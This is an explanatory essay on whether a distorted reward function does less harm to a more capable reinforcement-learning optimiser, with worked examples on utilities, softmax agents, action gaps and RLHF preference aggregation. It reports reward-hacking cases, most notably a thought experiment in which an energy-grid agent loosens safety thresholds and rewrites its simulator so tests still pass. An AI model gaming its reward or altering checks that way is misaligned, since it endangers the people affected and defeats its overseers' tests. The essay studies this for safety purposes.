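# Does a distorted reward function matter less to a more capable optimiser?

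## The question and the terms needed to answer it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer scores what happens and a program learns to behave in ways that maximise its total score. The reward function is the rule that assigns the scores. Designers rarely write one that matches exactly what they want, and sometimes they depart from it on purpose because extra rewards can make a hard task easier to learn. In both cases the program maximises something other than what the designer wants. Does this mismatch do less harm or more as the program gets better at maximising? There are serious arguments on each side, and weighing them requires fixed definitions of "harm" and "better at maximising".

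### Agents, policies and returns

The program is called an agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. The state then changes, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. For example, a robot in a maze might receive 1 on reaching the exit and 0 at every other step. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. It specifies which way to turn at each place in the maze, or how likely each turn is if the policy involves chance.

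What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of its rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the maze robot has a reason to take the shorter route. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. When outcomes depend partly on chance, policies are compared by their expected return, which is the average over what might happen. An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy beats. A policy that is optimal for one reward function can be very bad for another.

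### True reward, proxy reward and distortion

In a few domains, the designer can write down the right reward. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of chess, where a won position gets 1, a lost one gets −1, and everything else gets 0. This reward is complete because a player who wants to win cares about the queen only as a means of winning. Nobody can write a comparably complete reward for a household robot.

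Researchers distinguish the true reward function, which expresses what the designer wants, from the proxy reward function, which the agent receives. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats the proxy as an approximation of a true reward that the agent does not know.

Some proxies are written by hand. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, describe engineers who want a recommender system to improve its users' well-being but reward clicks or watch time instead, because well-being is hard to measure. Other proxies are learned from data. People compare pairs of behaviours, and a neural network fits a reward function to their choices. The function inherits the faults of those choices, which may be noisy, inconsistent or dependent on context, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating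 Reward Hacking* (2026). Designers also sometimes change a reward deliberately. Reward shaping, as *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) defines it, means adding reward to the original, usually to speed up training. For example, the maze robot might get a small reward for every step that brings it nearer the exit.

Proxies can also be mistaken in different ways. Pan and colleagues use the example of road traffic, where the designer wants short commutes and little acceleration. The proxy might put too little weight on acceleration, reward average speed instead of short commutes, or count speeds only on highways, which would push congestion into local streets. "Distortion" here means any difference between the proxy reward and the true reward, including shaping.

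To measure the harm a distorted reward function does, one has to score the agent's resulting behaviour by the true reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* instead measures the size of the distortion, averaging the absolute gap between proxy and true reward over the states and actions a policy visits. A distortion can be large by this measure and do no harm. If every reward is doubled, the gap becomes as large as the reward itself, but every policy's return also doubles, so the best policy is still the best. Van Roy notes that, in tasks that run indefinitely and are judged by average reward, preferences between policies do not depend on the scale of the rewards or on a constant shift.

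### Capability and the loss from distortion

Capability means how well an agent maximises the reward it receives, whatever that reward is. There is no single scale for it. Pan and colleagues use optimisation power, the range of policies that an agent can effectively search, and vary it through model size, amount of training, the fineness of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. Marklund and colleagues use a single parameter, λ. Their agent maximises λ times its expected proxy reward, minus a penalty for departing from a default mix of policies. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When λ is near 0, the agent stays close to the default, and as λ grows, it approaches a perfect maximiser.

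Capability could also be measured by planning depth, by the number of options an agent compares, or by how rarely it makes mistakes. These measures can rank the same agents differently. Suppose one chess program looks ten moves ahead but makes a random blunder once a game, and another looks only two moves ahead but never blunders. The first is more capable by planning depth but less capable by error rate. Pan and colleagues add that larger models do not always make more capable agents. A bounded agent is one that cannot find the best policy for its reward because it lacks computation, memory, data or an adequate representation of the task.

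Now take two agents of the same capability c, one with the true reward and one with the proxy. Let T(c) be the true return of the agent with the true reward, and P(c) the true return of the agent with the proxy. The loss from distortion is

L(c) = T(c) − P(c).

Both terms measure true return, not the agent's score on the proxy. L(c) can be negative, which means that the distortion helps. For example, a bounded robot that would otherwise never have found the exit may do much better with a few well-placed extra rewards.

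L(c) differs from regret, the more familiar quantity, which compares the agent's policy with some reference policy. If the reference is the optimal policy, with true return V*, then the regret of an agent with the proxy splits into two parts:

V* − P(c) = [V* − T(c)] + L(c).

The bracketed term is the loss caused by the agent's limited capability, which would remain even if the reward were flawless. Only L(c) is the loss caused by the distortion, so an agent can have large regret even when L(c) is zero.

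If an agent is too weak for its reward to affect its behaviour, it acts the same with either reward function, so its L is zero by definition. On a capability scale that starts with such an agent, a distortion that ever does harm must do more harm at some higher capability than at the bottom, so the loss can shrink with capability only from some point onwards. Some scales instead start with an agent that responds to its reward. For example, a planner that looks one step ahead responds strongly to the immediate reward, so an error in that reward can cause a large loss even at the shallowest planning depth.

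### Three meanings of "matters less"

"The distortion matters less to a more capable agent" could mean that the loss L(c) falls as capability c rises, or that the loss falls as a share of the attainable return, L(c)/T(c). It could also mean only that the true return P(c) keeps rising, so that a designer who has to use the proxy is still better off with the more capable agent.

The share needs a zero point, because otherwise adding a constant to every return would change the percentage and nothing else. A sensible choice is what the designer would have without a capable agent. Marklund and colleagues define a similar quantity, the "contemporary value", as the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the particular environment or preferences. In their example of an agent that maintains an energy grid's software, it is the value of the grid as people run it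 now.

The table shows four invented cases, with returns measured from such a zero point. In each case, a weak agent would earn 10 with the true reward and a strong agent would earn 100.

| Case | True return with the proxy, weak → strong | Loss | Loss as a share | Which meanings hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 → 98 | 4 → 2 | 40% → 2% | all three |
| 2 | 8 → 90 | 2 → 10 | 20% → 10% | falling share, rising return |
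| 3 | 9 → 60 | 1 → 40 | 10% → 40% | rising return only |
| 4 | 8 → 5 | 2 → 95 | 20% → 95% | none |

A falling loss is the strongest of the claims. T(c) rises with c by the definition of capability, so if the loss falls, P(c) must rise, and the share must also fall as long as the distortion does harm. A falling share in turn implies a rising return, provided the agent stays above the zero point. Below it, the share can drop from 200% to 150% while the true return falls from −10 to −50. The converse implications do not hold, as cases 2 and 3 show.

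Which meaning a person needs depends on the decision. P(c) is the quantity to use when choosing between two agents for a fixed proxy, and L(c) is the one to use when deciding whether to work another month on the reward function, because it measures the gain from a perfect correction. In case 3 the designer should install the stronger agent, but the gain from repairing the reward is then 40, up from 1 with the weaker agent.

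### Two intuitions and a small example

The optimistic intuition starts from how little a perfect optimiser needs to know. In chess, if win and loss are the only outcomes, a perfect player needs to know only that winning is better, and it makes the same moves whether a win scores 1 or 1,000. A player that looks four moves ahead seldom sees the end of the game, so it relies on scores for the positions it can see, with values for features such as a queen or a sheltered king. It has to trade these features off against each other, so it uses the sizes of the values as well as their order, and an error in any of them can make it lose. On this view, weak agents depend on every number, while strong agents depend on hardly any. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* describes an example from reward shaping, a form of added reward that leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.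 It may help or hinder a learner but cannot mislead a perfect optimiser.

Pessimists focus on search. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) argues that if the reward is even slightly wrong, a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and end up closer to what the designer wanted. It infers that correct specification can become more important as algorithms improve. The premise is that P(c) can fall, but the conclusion is only that L(c) can rise, which is a weaker claim and would also hold in case 3, where the true return goes up.

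Marklund and colleagues use a thought experiment about their energy-grid agent to show why they locate the danger in competence. If the agent acted at random, hardly any of its changes to the software would be accepted. Suppose instead that it is extremely competent and that its proxy counts outages and passed simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. Behaviour that scores high on the proxy and badly on the true reward is usually called reward hacking.

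Not every example of reward hacking supports the pessimist, however. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Flipping was easier than stacking, so although the example shows that the reward was wrong, it gives no reason to think that a less capable arm would have come closer to stacking.

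The two intuitions are less opposed than they sound, because they concern different cases. The optimist assumes that the errors leave the best option with the highest score. The pessimist assumes there are so many options that some bad one scores higher than the best, and that only a good searcher will find it. An example with three options is enough to show the difference.

Suppose options A, B and C are truly worth 3, 2 and 0, and the proxy values A and C correctly but puts B at 2.9. A perfect optimiser still takes A and loses nothing. If the proxy instead puts B at 3.1, the optimiser takes B, so L = 3 − 2 = 1. The error has grown only from 0.9 to 1.1, but the loss has risen from zero to a third of the attainable value. Increasing the error further doesn't change the loss, since the optimiser still takes B and loses 1 even if the proxy puts B at 50.

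The answer depends on both the kind of distortion and the kind of capability. An agent with a narrow search might compare only B and C. It takes B under the true reward and under both proxies, so its loss is zero. If its search widens to all three options and the proxy puts B at 3.1, the agent still takes B and still earns 2, but its loss becomes 1 because an agent with the true reward would now take A. A different agent might compare all three options but sometimes slip. The sizes of the numbers can affect how often it slips, so even a proxy that puts B at 2.9 may change what it earns.

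## When only the ranking of outcomes counts

In the three-option example, valuing B at 2.9 instead of 2 did not harm a perfect optimiser, because the ranking was still A, B, C. The optimistic intuition generalises from cases like this. It holds if the agent knows which outcome each action will produce and if the values are assigned to whole outcomes rather than to steps along the way.

If both conditions hold, the agent takes the action whose outcome has the highest value. Suppose every value u is replaced by f(u), where f is any strictly increasing function, such as doubling or adding 100. The same outcome stays at the top, because f(u(x)) is greater than f(u(y)) exactly when u(x) is greater than u(y). Utilities are called ordinal if only their order is meaningful, and cardinal if the relative sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful too.

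This result depends little on capability. An agent that finds only five of a thousand options takes the best of those five under either set of numbers, so an order-preserving distortion does it no harm either. Breadth of search starts to matter when the distortion changes part of the ranking. If the proxy swaps B and C, an optimiser that compares all three options still takes A, but one that finds only B and C takes C and loses 2. The optimist is right to that extent, because errors in ranking the inferior options among themselves can hurt only an optimiser that fails to find the best option.

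### Choices between lotteries

Most actions have uncertain consequences. Decision theorists call a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities a lottery. Suppose there are four outcomes. Lottery X gives the best or the third-best, each with probability 0.5. Lottery Y gives the second-best with probability 0.99 and the worst with probability 0.01. The table shows each lottery's expected value under two sets of numbers that rank the four outcomes in the same order.

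| Values, best to worst | Lottery X | Lottery Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 1, 0 | 5.5 | 8.91 |
| 10, 3, 2, 0 | 6 | 2.97 |

If the first row holds the true values and the second row the proxy, a perfect maximiser takes X and gets 5.5 when it could have had 8.91. More skill would not reduce this loss of 3.41, because the agent has already worked out both expected values correctly.

Some pairs of lotteries can be compared using only the ranking of their outcomes. If, for every outcome, one lottery has at least as high a chance as the other of yielding something at least that good, then its expected value is at least as high under any values that increase with the ranking. X and Y cannot be compared this way, because X has the better chance of the best outcome (0.5 against 0), but Y has the better chance of at least the second-best (0.99 against 0.5).

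The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s what kind of numbers such choices require. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate their four conditions on an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
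- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferable.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

Preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. This function is unique up to a positive affine change, meaning that au + b represents the same preferences for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. The preferences therefore determine the ratios between differences in utility, but not the zero point or the unit.

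Continuity makes those ratios measurable. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the utility of any outcome in between is its break-even probability p. In the table, the second-best outcome has a break-even probability of 0.9 in the first row and 0.3 in the second. Cardinal information is therefore a ranking of lotteries, so "only the ranking matters" is true of a perfect optimiser provided the ranking covers lotteries and not just outcomes.

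This also explains why chess suits the optimist. If a game can only be won or lost, every order-preserving change to the rewards is a positive affine change, so the best move is the same whether a win scores 1 or 1,000, even against an unpredictable opponent. This no longer holds when draws are possible. Suppose a player can force a draw or try a risky attack that wins 40% of the time and loses otherwise. With a win at 1 and a loss at −1, the attack has an expected value of −0.2. The player should take the draw if it scores 0 and attack if it scores −0.5.

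### Rewards that add up over time

The sizes of rewards can matter even when nothing is random. Suppose one course of action earns rewards of 2 and 2 over two steps, while another earns 3 and 0. Without discounting, the first has the higher return, 4 against 3. Squaring each reward keeps the rewards in the same order, but it reverses the ranking of the returns, because the first course now earns 8 and the second earns 9.

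Bowling and colleagues examine how much freedom a designer has here by studying Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. They take goals to be preferences between lotteries over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions are almost enough to establish the hypothesis, because one can define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened since the start, and a bounded agent may be unable to remember it all.

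For a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, Temporal γ-Indifference. When the same step t is placed before two histories A and B, the resulting preference must be γ(t) times as strong as the preference between A and B alone, where γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may vary with the step. A ranking can express strength of preference if it includes lotteries over outcomes. A is better than B by as much as C is better than D exactly when an even chance of A or D is as good as an even chance of B or C.

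Under all five conditions a suitable reward exists, and it is unique up to a positive scale factor. The designer can still double every reward but can no longer add a constant to each. For example, if the maze robot has γ = 0.99 and its run ends at the exit, adding 0.1 to the reward at every step raises the value of leaving after 15 steps from 0.86 to about 2.3. But wandering forever is then worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99), or 10, so the best policy is never to leave. Van Roy's tasks avoid this problem because they run indefinitely and count average reward, so every policy collects the constant equally often. Some additions that vary from state to state, such as potential-based shaping, also leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

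### When the agent becomes more reliable

There is a better argument that capability makes the sizes irrelevant. A weak agent has to weigh the chance of failure, the argument goes, whereas a strong one can simply go and get the best outcome. Suppose an agent that tries for the best outcome, worth u₁, gets it with probability p and otherwise ends up with the worst, worth u₃. It could instead take the second-best, worth u₂, for certain. Trying is better when

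p > (u₂ − u₃)/(u₁ − u₃).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability of the second-best outcome. It is below 1 whenever u₁ is above u₂, so for any fixed utilities, a sufficiently reliable agent should try for the best outcome, and above that threshold the exact utilities no longer affect its choice. However, no value of p below 1 is high enough for every set of utilities with the same ranking. With utilities of 10, 9 and 0, the agent needs p above 0.9. With 10, 9.9 and 0 it needs p above 0.99, and with 10, 9 and −1,000,000 it needs p above about 0.999999. An agent that fails once in a thousand attempts should therefore try for the best outcome in the first two cases but not in the third.

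In this example, the proxy makes the agent choose wrongly only when p lies between the true break-even probability and the proxy's. The table shows one proxy that makes the agent too bold and another that makes it too cautious.

| Reliability p | Too bold: true values 10, 9, 0; proxy 10, 5, 0 | Too cautious: true values 10, 5, 0; proxy 10, 9, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 3 |
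| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

In both columns the loss is zero when the agent is unreliable, positive when it is moderately reliable, and zero again when it is highly reliable. The bold agent does worst just above p = 0.5, where it gives up a certain 9 for a gamble worth little more than 5. At that point, becoming more reliable lowers its true return. The cautious agent's loss grows until p reaches 0.9, because it keeps declining a gamble that is getting better.

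The losses from the two errors also differ as the agent nears perfect reliability. An agent that gambles wrongly loses less than (1 − p)(u₁ − u₃), whatever the value of u₂. This loss must fade as p approaches 1 if the gap between best and worst is bounded, but it need not if failure can be arbitrarily bad. The loss from excess caution has no such limit and can stay large even when p is close to 1. With true values of 10, 1 and 0, a proxy that changes only the second value, to 9.99, makes an agent with p = 0.998 settle for 1 when it could expect 9.98 from gambling.

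The argument also assumes that only the agent's own limits keep p below 1. Practice and better planning can remove blunders, and better information can remove some uncertainty about the world. None of these helps if an unpredictable coin flip determines which of lottery X's two outcomes occurs. The optimist's conclusion therefore holds in settings that a capable agent can control almost completely.

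### Measuring optimisation by rank alone

Some researchers define optimisation without cardinal values. If their definitions covered everything an optimiser does, the sizes of rewards would be a detail of how people happen to build agents. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes the best-known measure, which divides the number of possible outcomes by the number at least as good as the one achieved, then takes the base-2 logarithm. Achieving the second-best of eight outcomes therefore scores log₂(8/2), or 2 bits. If the outcomes would not be equally likely without an optimiser, the measure uses their probabilities in that case instead of counts. A high score means that chance would rarely produce an outcome at least as good.

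*Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Altair, 2023) builds on this measure. Altair calls the number of bits for a single state its absolute optimisation, and the difference in bits between two states their relative optimisation. A space probe that rolls to the bottom of a crater counts as optimised under an ordering that ranks lower positions higher, even though the probe has no goals. Altair says the ordering is "emphatically not a utility function", because the measure does not depend on how much better one state is than another.

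A ranking of outcomes is enough to score a finished result, but not to compare two agents over a period of time, since positions in a ranking cannot be added or averaged. One can compare the agents at a chosen moment, or by their worst, median or best state, but each choice can favour a different agent, and there is no basis in the ranking for picking one. A ranking is also not enough for choosing between uncertain plans, which an agent has to do. Yudkowsky introduces a utility function for this purpose, to rate each plan by its expected utility.

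Averaging the bits does not avoid the need for utilities, because it gives the outcomes cardinal values that reflect how rare they are, not how good they are. If the four outcomes behind lotteries X and Y are equally likely by default, they score 2, 1, 0.42 and 0 bits from best to worst. X then averages 1.21 bits and Y 0.99, so X ranks higher even when the true values are 10, 9, 1 and 0 and Y is much better. If the default probabilities are instead 0.10, 0.02, 0.44 and 0.44, Y ranks higher, with about 3.0 bits to X's 2.1, although nobody's preferences have changed.

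In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Oldenziel (2023) look for a measure that does use utilities, but they leave the problem open. They think reaching the second-best of three outcomes should count for more if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. The measure must also not depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of a utility scale. They try measuring each outcome's utility relative to that of the worst outcome, then taking the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The resulting score doesn't depend on the zero or unit, but it does depend on what counts as the worst outcome. With four equally likely outcomes worth 10, 9, 1 and 0, achieving the best scores 1 bit. Adding an outcome that never happens and is worth −1,000 raises the score to almost 2 bits, which is what the ranking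 alone would have given.

In a comment on their post, Altair uses this distinction to separate optimisation from agency. He argues that an agent needs utilities to choose between actions with uncertain outcomes, whereas natural selection and gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks) only move a state up a ranking. For an agent that maximises expected return, the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order.

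### Rewards built from many people's comparisons

Developers often fit the reward for a language model to people's choices between pairs of answers. If a person always chooses the answer they prefer, even slightly, the choices contain a ranking and nothing else. Real choices are noisier, and the noise carries information. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person with utilities u picks x over y with probability

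1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

where β measures how reliably choices follow utility. Someone who picks x 99% of the time cares more about the difference than someone who picks it 60% of the time, so many repeated choices by one person would reveal that person's utilities up to a constant.

In practice, a developer collects a few choices from each of many people who disagree. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much average utility this can lose. They divide the best average utility that any permitted policy could give the population by the average utility of the policy that training produces, and take the worst case over populations. A ratio of 1 is perfect. They call this ratio "distortion", a term from voting theory, but this report calls it the "welfare ratio" to avoid confusion with a distorted reward function.

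Their central example shows how strength of preference gets lost. Let β be 5, and let utilities run from 0 to 1. A fifth of the population values option *a* at 1 and every other option at 0. Everyone else values *a* at 0 and every other option at 0.1. The minority picks *a* over any other option 99% of the time, and the majority picks the other option 62% of the time. Across the whole population, *a* wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, as does every other option, even though the average utility is 0.2 for *a* and 0.08 for each of the others. A preference ten times as strong moves the choice probability only about four times as far from 50%, because the probability cannot go above 100%.

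If each person supplies one comparison, no method can pick a out of such data, however many people take part. Gölz and colleagues prove that with many options the guaranteed welfare ratio can never be better than

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.5 for β = 5, and grows roughly as β/2 from there. More reliable choices make the worst case worse, since they follow the order of a person's preferences more closely and reveal less about their strength. A more capable optimiser doesn't help, because the missing information never reached the reward.

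How much worse a method does than this bound depends on how it uses the comparisons. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits one reward to everyone's choices and then maximises it, usually while keeping the model close to a reference policy. Its worst-case welfare ratio can grow exponentially with β under that restriction, but grows at least in proportion to β and at most with β² without it.

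The exponential case has three options. Most people value c at 1, a at 1/β and b at 0, while a tiny minority values only b. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, so the fitted rewards for a and b reflect how often each beats c. With β = 10 and a minority of one person in 4,000, b beats c in about 0.030% of comparisons and a beats c in about 0.025%, so b gets the higher reward even though a gives the population 400 times as much utility on average. An unrestricted optimiser would produce c, so the faulty comparison between a and b would not affect it. But if the reference policy almost never produces c, a model that has to stay close to it can in effect choose only between a and b, and it chooses b. The restriction makes the faulty comparison matter, just as a narrow search did when outcomes were certain.

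Gölz and colleagues also analyse an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which does not fit a reward function. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats, on average, in head-to-head comparisons. Its worst-case welfare ratio equals the best possible bound, whether or not the choice of policies is restricted.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026). They trace the exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference policy produces. In the three-option case, c fills the comparisons but is almost absent from the model's output. For a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards, they show that in a representative range of restrictions the welfare ratio grows in proportion to βB, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the mismatch. If the two distributions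 match, the ratio grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Developers who collect comparisons on their own model's answers therefore avoid the exponential growth. The β/2 bound still applies to them because it comes from the data, not the algorithm.

Extra information about users makes it possible to get below that bound. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let a model give different answers to different groups of users. If half the users value only the first of two answers and half only the second, any single policy earns an average of 0.5, while a policy that can answer each group differently earns 1. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is free to give, the welfare ratio for that group approaches 1, because a ranking is enough to identify that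 answer. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring welfare with held-out ratings. The average welfare ratio of the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF.

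## How imperfect optimisers respond to the size of rewards

If outcomes are certain and an agent always takes the highest-scoring option it has found, a distortion that keeps the options in the same order does no harm. But many agents sometimes pass over the highest-scoring option they have found, and some do so more often when the scores are close. For that last group, the sizes of the rewards matter even when outcomes are certain.

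### An agent that slips more often when rewards are close

The standard model of such an agent is the softmax chooser, also known as the Boltzmann chooser. It picks option i, with reward rᵢ, with probability

exp(βrᵢ) / [exp(βr₁) + exp(βr₂) + …].

At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the highest-scoring option almost every time, so β can measure capability. With two options, this choice rule is the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the agent instead of to people comparing answers. The rule also describes Marklund and colleagues' agent, with λ in place of β, if that agent picks every option equally often by default.

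Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change a softmax chooser's choice probabilities, but doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. The scale of the rewards therefore affects a softmax chooser's behaviour but not a perfect maximiser's.

Options A, B and C are again truly worth 3, 2 and 0. The table shows the loss from distortion when the proxy values B at 2.9, which keeps the order, and at 3.1, which puts B above A.

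| β | Loss with B at 2.9 | Loss with B at 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 100 | nearly 0 | nearly 1 |

When the proxy reward for B is 2.9, the loss is greatest near β = 4. At that level, an agent with the true reward would pick A 98% of the time, but an agent with the proxy picks A only 60% of the time because the two rewards are so close. A much weaker agent chooses badly under either reward, and a much stronger one reliably picks A even when the rewards are 3 and 2.9. So a distortion that preserves the order of the options can hurt a moderately capable agent more than a weak or perfect one.

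The true return still rises with β throughout this case. The expected true reward changes with β at a rate equal to the covariance of the true and proxy rewards under the agent's current choices, which is never negative if both rewards rank the options in the same order. A designer who has to use the 2.9 proxy is therefore always better off with a more capable softmax agent, even where the loss is growing. With B at 3.1 instead, the true return rises from 1.67 to about 2.45 near β = 1.7 and then falls towards 2.

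No finite β makes every order-preserving distortion harmless. If the proxy gives B a reward of 2.99, an agent with β = 100 loses 0.27, the same amount that an agent with β = 10 lost when the proxy gave B 2.9.

These results depend on the kind of mistake the agent makes. Suppose an agent picks at random one time in ten and otherwise takes the highest-scoring option. Its mistakes don't depend on how close the scores are, so it behaves the same whether B scores 2 or 2.9 and loses nothing from the change. Evidence that an agent is imperfect is therefore not enough to show that reward sizes affect its behaviour.

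### The action gap

The action gap is the margin between the best action and the second-best. A softmax agent chooses the best action over the second-best with odds of exp(β × gap) to 1. For odds of 99 to 1, β times the gap must be about 4.6. The agent therefore needs a β of about 4.6 under the true reward, where the gap is 1, and about 46 under the proxy, which shrinks the gap to 0.1.

A distortion can also widen the gap. If B's proxy reward is 1, an agent with β = 1 earns 2.76 instead of 2.64, a gain of 0.12. At β = 10 the gain is less than 0.0001. As the optimist expects, the distortion helps a weak agent and makes almost no difference to a strong one.

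In tasks with many steps, the gap is the difference in long-run value between the best action and the next best. An action's long-run value is the expected return from taking it now and acting optimally afterwards, which a learner has to estimate. If every estimate is off by less than half the gap, the best action still has the highest estimate, so a wider gap allows larger errors.

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, studied this with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state and corrects the estimates with experience. In a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, they drew about ten million random reward functions and found 5,000 that made the intended policy optimal. A perfect optimiser would behave identically under all 5,000, but Q-learning approached the intended policy at very different speeds. They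 then computed rewards that gave a wide action gap and also required little looking ahead. Over 100,000 steps, the learner preferred the intended action 88,364 times with these rewards and 83,666 times with the original ones. Because the new rewards were designed to have both properties, the gap may account for only part of the improvement.

Their second test used a corridor of 60 states with a discount factor of 0.95. One reward function, the goal reward, gives 1 at the far end and 0 before that. The other, the step penalty, gives −1 for every step until the agent gets there. At the start of the corridor, a wasted step reduces the return by 0.95⁵⁹ × 0.05, or 0.0024, under the goal reward and by 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.0485, under the step penalty. Sowerby and colleagues report these figures as the action gaps. The two functions imply the same preferences, since every policy's return under the step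 penalty is 20 times its return under the goal reward, minus 20. Q-learning still learned faster with the step penalty.

Besides widening the gap, the step penalty encouraged exploration. The learner's estimates started at zero, which is better than anything it can experience under the penalty, so it kept trying new actions. Under the goal reward, it wandered at random until it reached the end. Sowerby and colleagues also compared two reward functions that give every state its own value, and the learner did much worse with the one whose action gap was near zero.

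Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, prove how much a wide gap can guarantee. In their setting, a designer adds rewards to an agent's own reward function to steer its behaviour, and the agent follows a many-step version of the softmax rule. Suppose that slightly changing the added rewards would not change the agent's best policy. The designer then gets at least a share

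1 − 2 ln|A| / [βb(1 − γ)]

of what a perfect optimiser would deliver. Here |A| is the number of actions, and b is the difference in return between the agent's best policy and the next-best policy that involves no chance. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and b = 1, a guarantee of 90% requires β of about 277. If b is 0.1, it requires ten times as much. The bound is a worst case and promises nothing when β is small, but it has the same structure as the one-step example, since capability and the gap enter only as a product.

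Wu and colleagues tested this in three simulated environments. In one, the agent is an attacker moving from cell to cell on a 6 × 6 grid, and the designer is a defender who places two decoy rewards to lure the attacker away from the real targets. One pair of decoys left the attacker almost indifferent between policies. Making the decoys 9% and 5% larger removed this near-indifference. Against a perfect optimiser that broke ties in the defender's favour, either pair would give the defender 0.433. At β = 100, the larger decoys gave the defender 0.429 and the smaller ones 0.335. Even at β = 100,000, the smaller ones gave only 0.414.

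### Reward variance and learning speed

The softmax chooser's skill is fixed, but many agents get their skill by learning from the reward itself. Language models usually learn from rewards by policy gradient. The model produces sample outputs, and the algorithm adjusts its parameters to make outputs with above-average reward more likely. In the simplest case each output y has one adjustable score, which changes at the rate

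π(y) × [r(y) − average reward],

where π(y) is the probability of producing y. If all the outputs the model is likely to produce have nearly the same reward, hardly anything changes, even if the reward ranks them perfectly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) formalise this observation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using reward variance, which measures how widely the rewards of the model's own outputs are spread. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the initial variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time tenfold. This lower bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy.

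An accurate reward model can therefore train a policy slowly. Accuracy here means the share of output pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. For a simplified policy with one adjustable score per output, Razin and colleagues show that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with one that ranks almost every pair incorrectly. Training is fast with the inaccurate model because it gives a single good output a much higher reward than all the others.

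To test this on real language models, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five proxies on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying how many of the comparisons came from the language model's own outputs. They made a sixth by moving the true rewards closer together without changing their order. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they used each one to train Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, for six passes through the prompts. The table gives four of the seven rewards.

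| Reward used for training | Initial variance | Accuracy on the model's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the model's own outputs | 0.630 | 66% |
| Proxy trained only on other outputs | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true return much more slowly than training on the less accurate proxies did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own outputs, and 0.94 with an average of the two. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and the negative one arises partly because Razin and colleagues deliberately made one of the models accurate but slow to train on.

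For the first couple of training passes, a learned proxy also worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the true return levelled off sooner under a proxy than under the true reward and could fall, as the model began to exploit the proxy's errors. If capability is measured by the amount of training, this distortion helps at first and then does harm.

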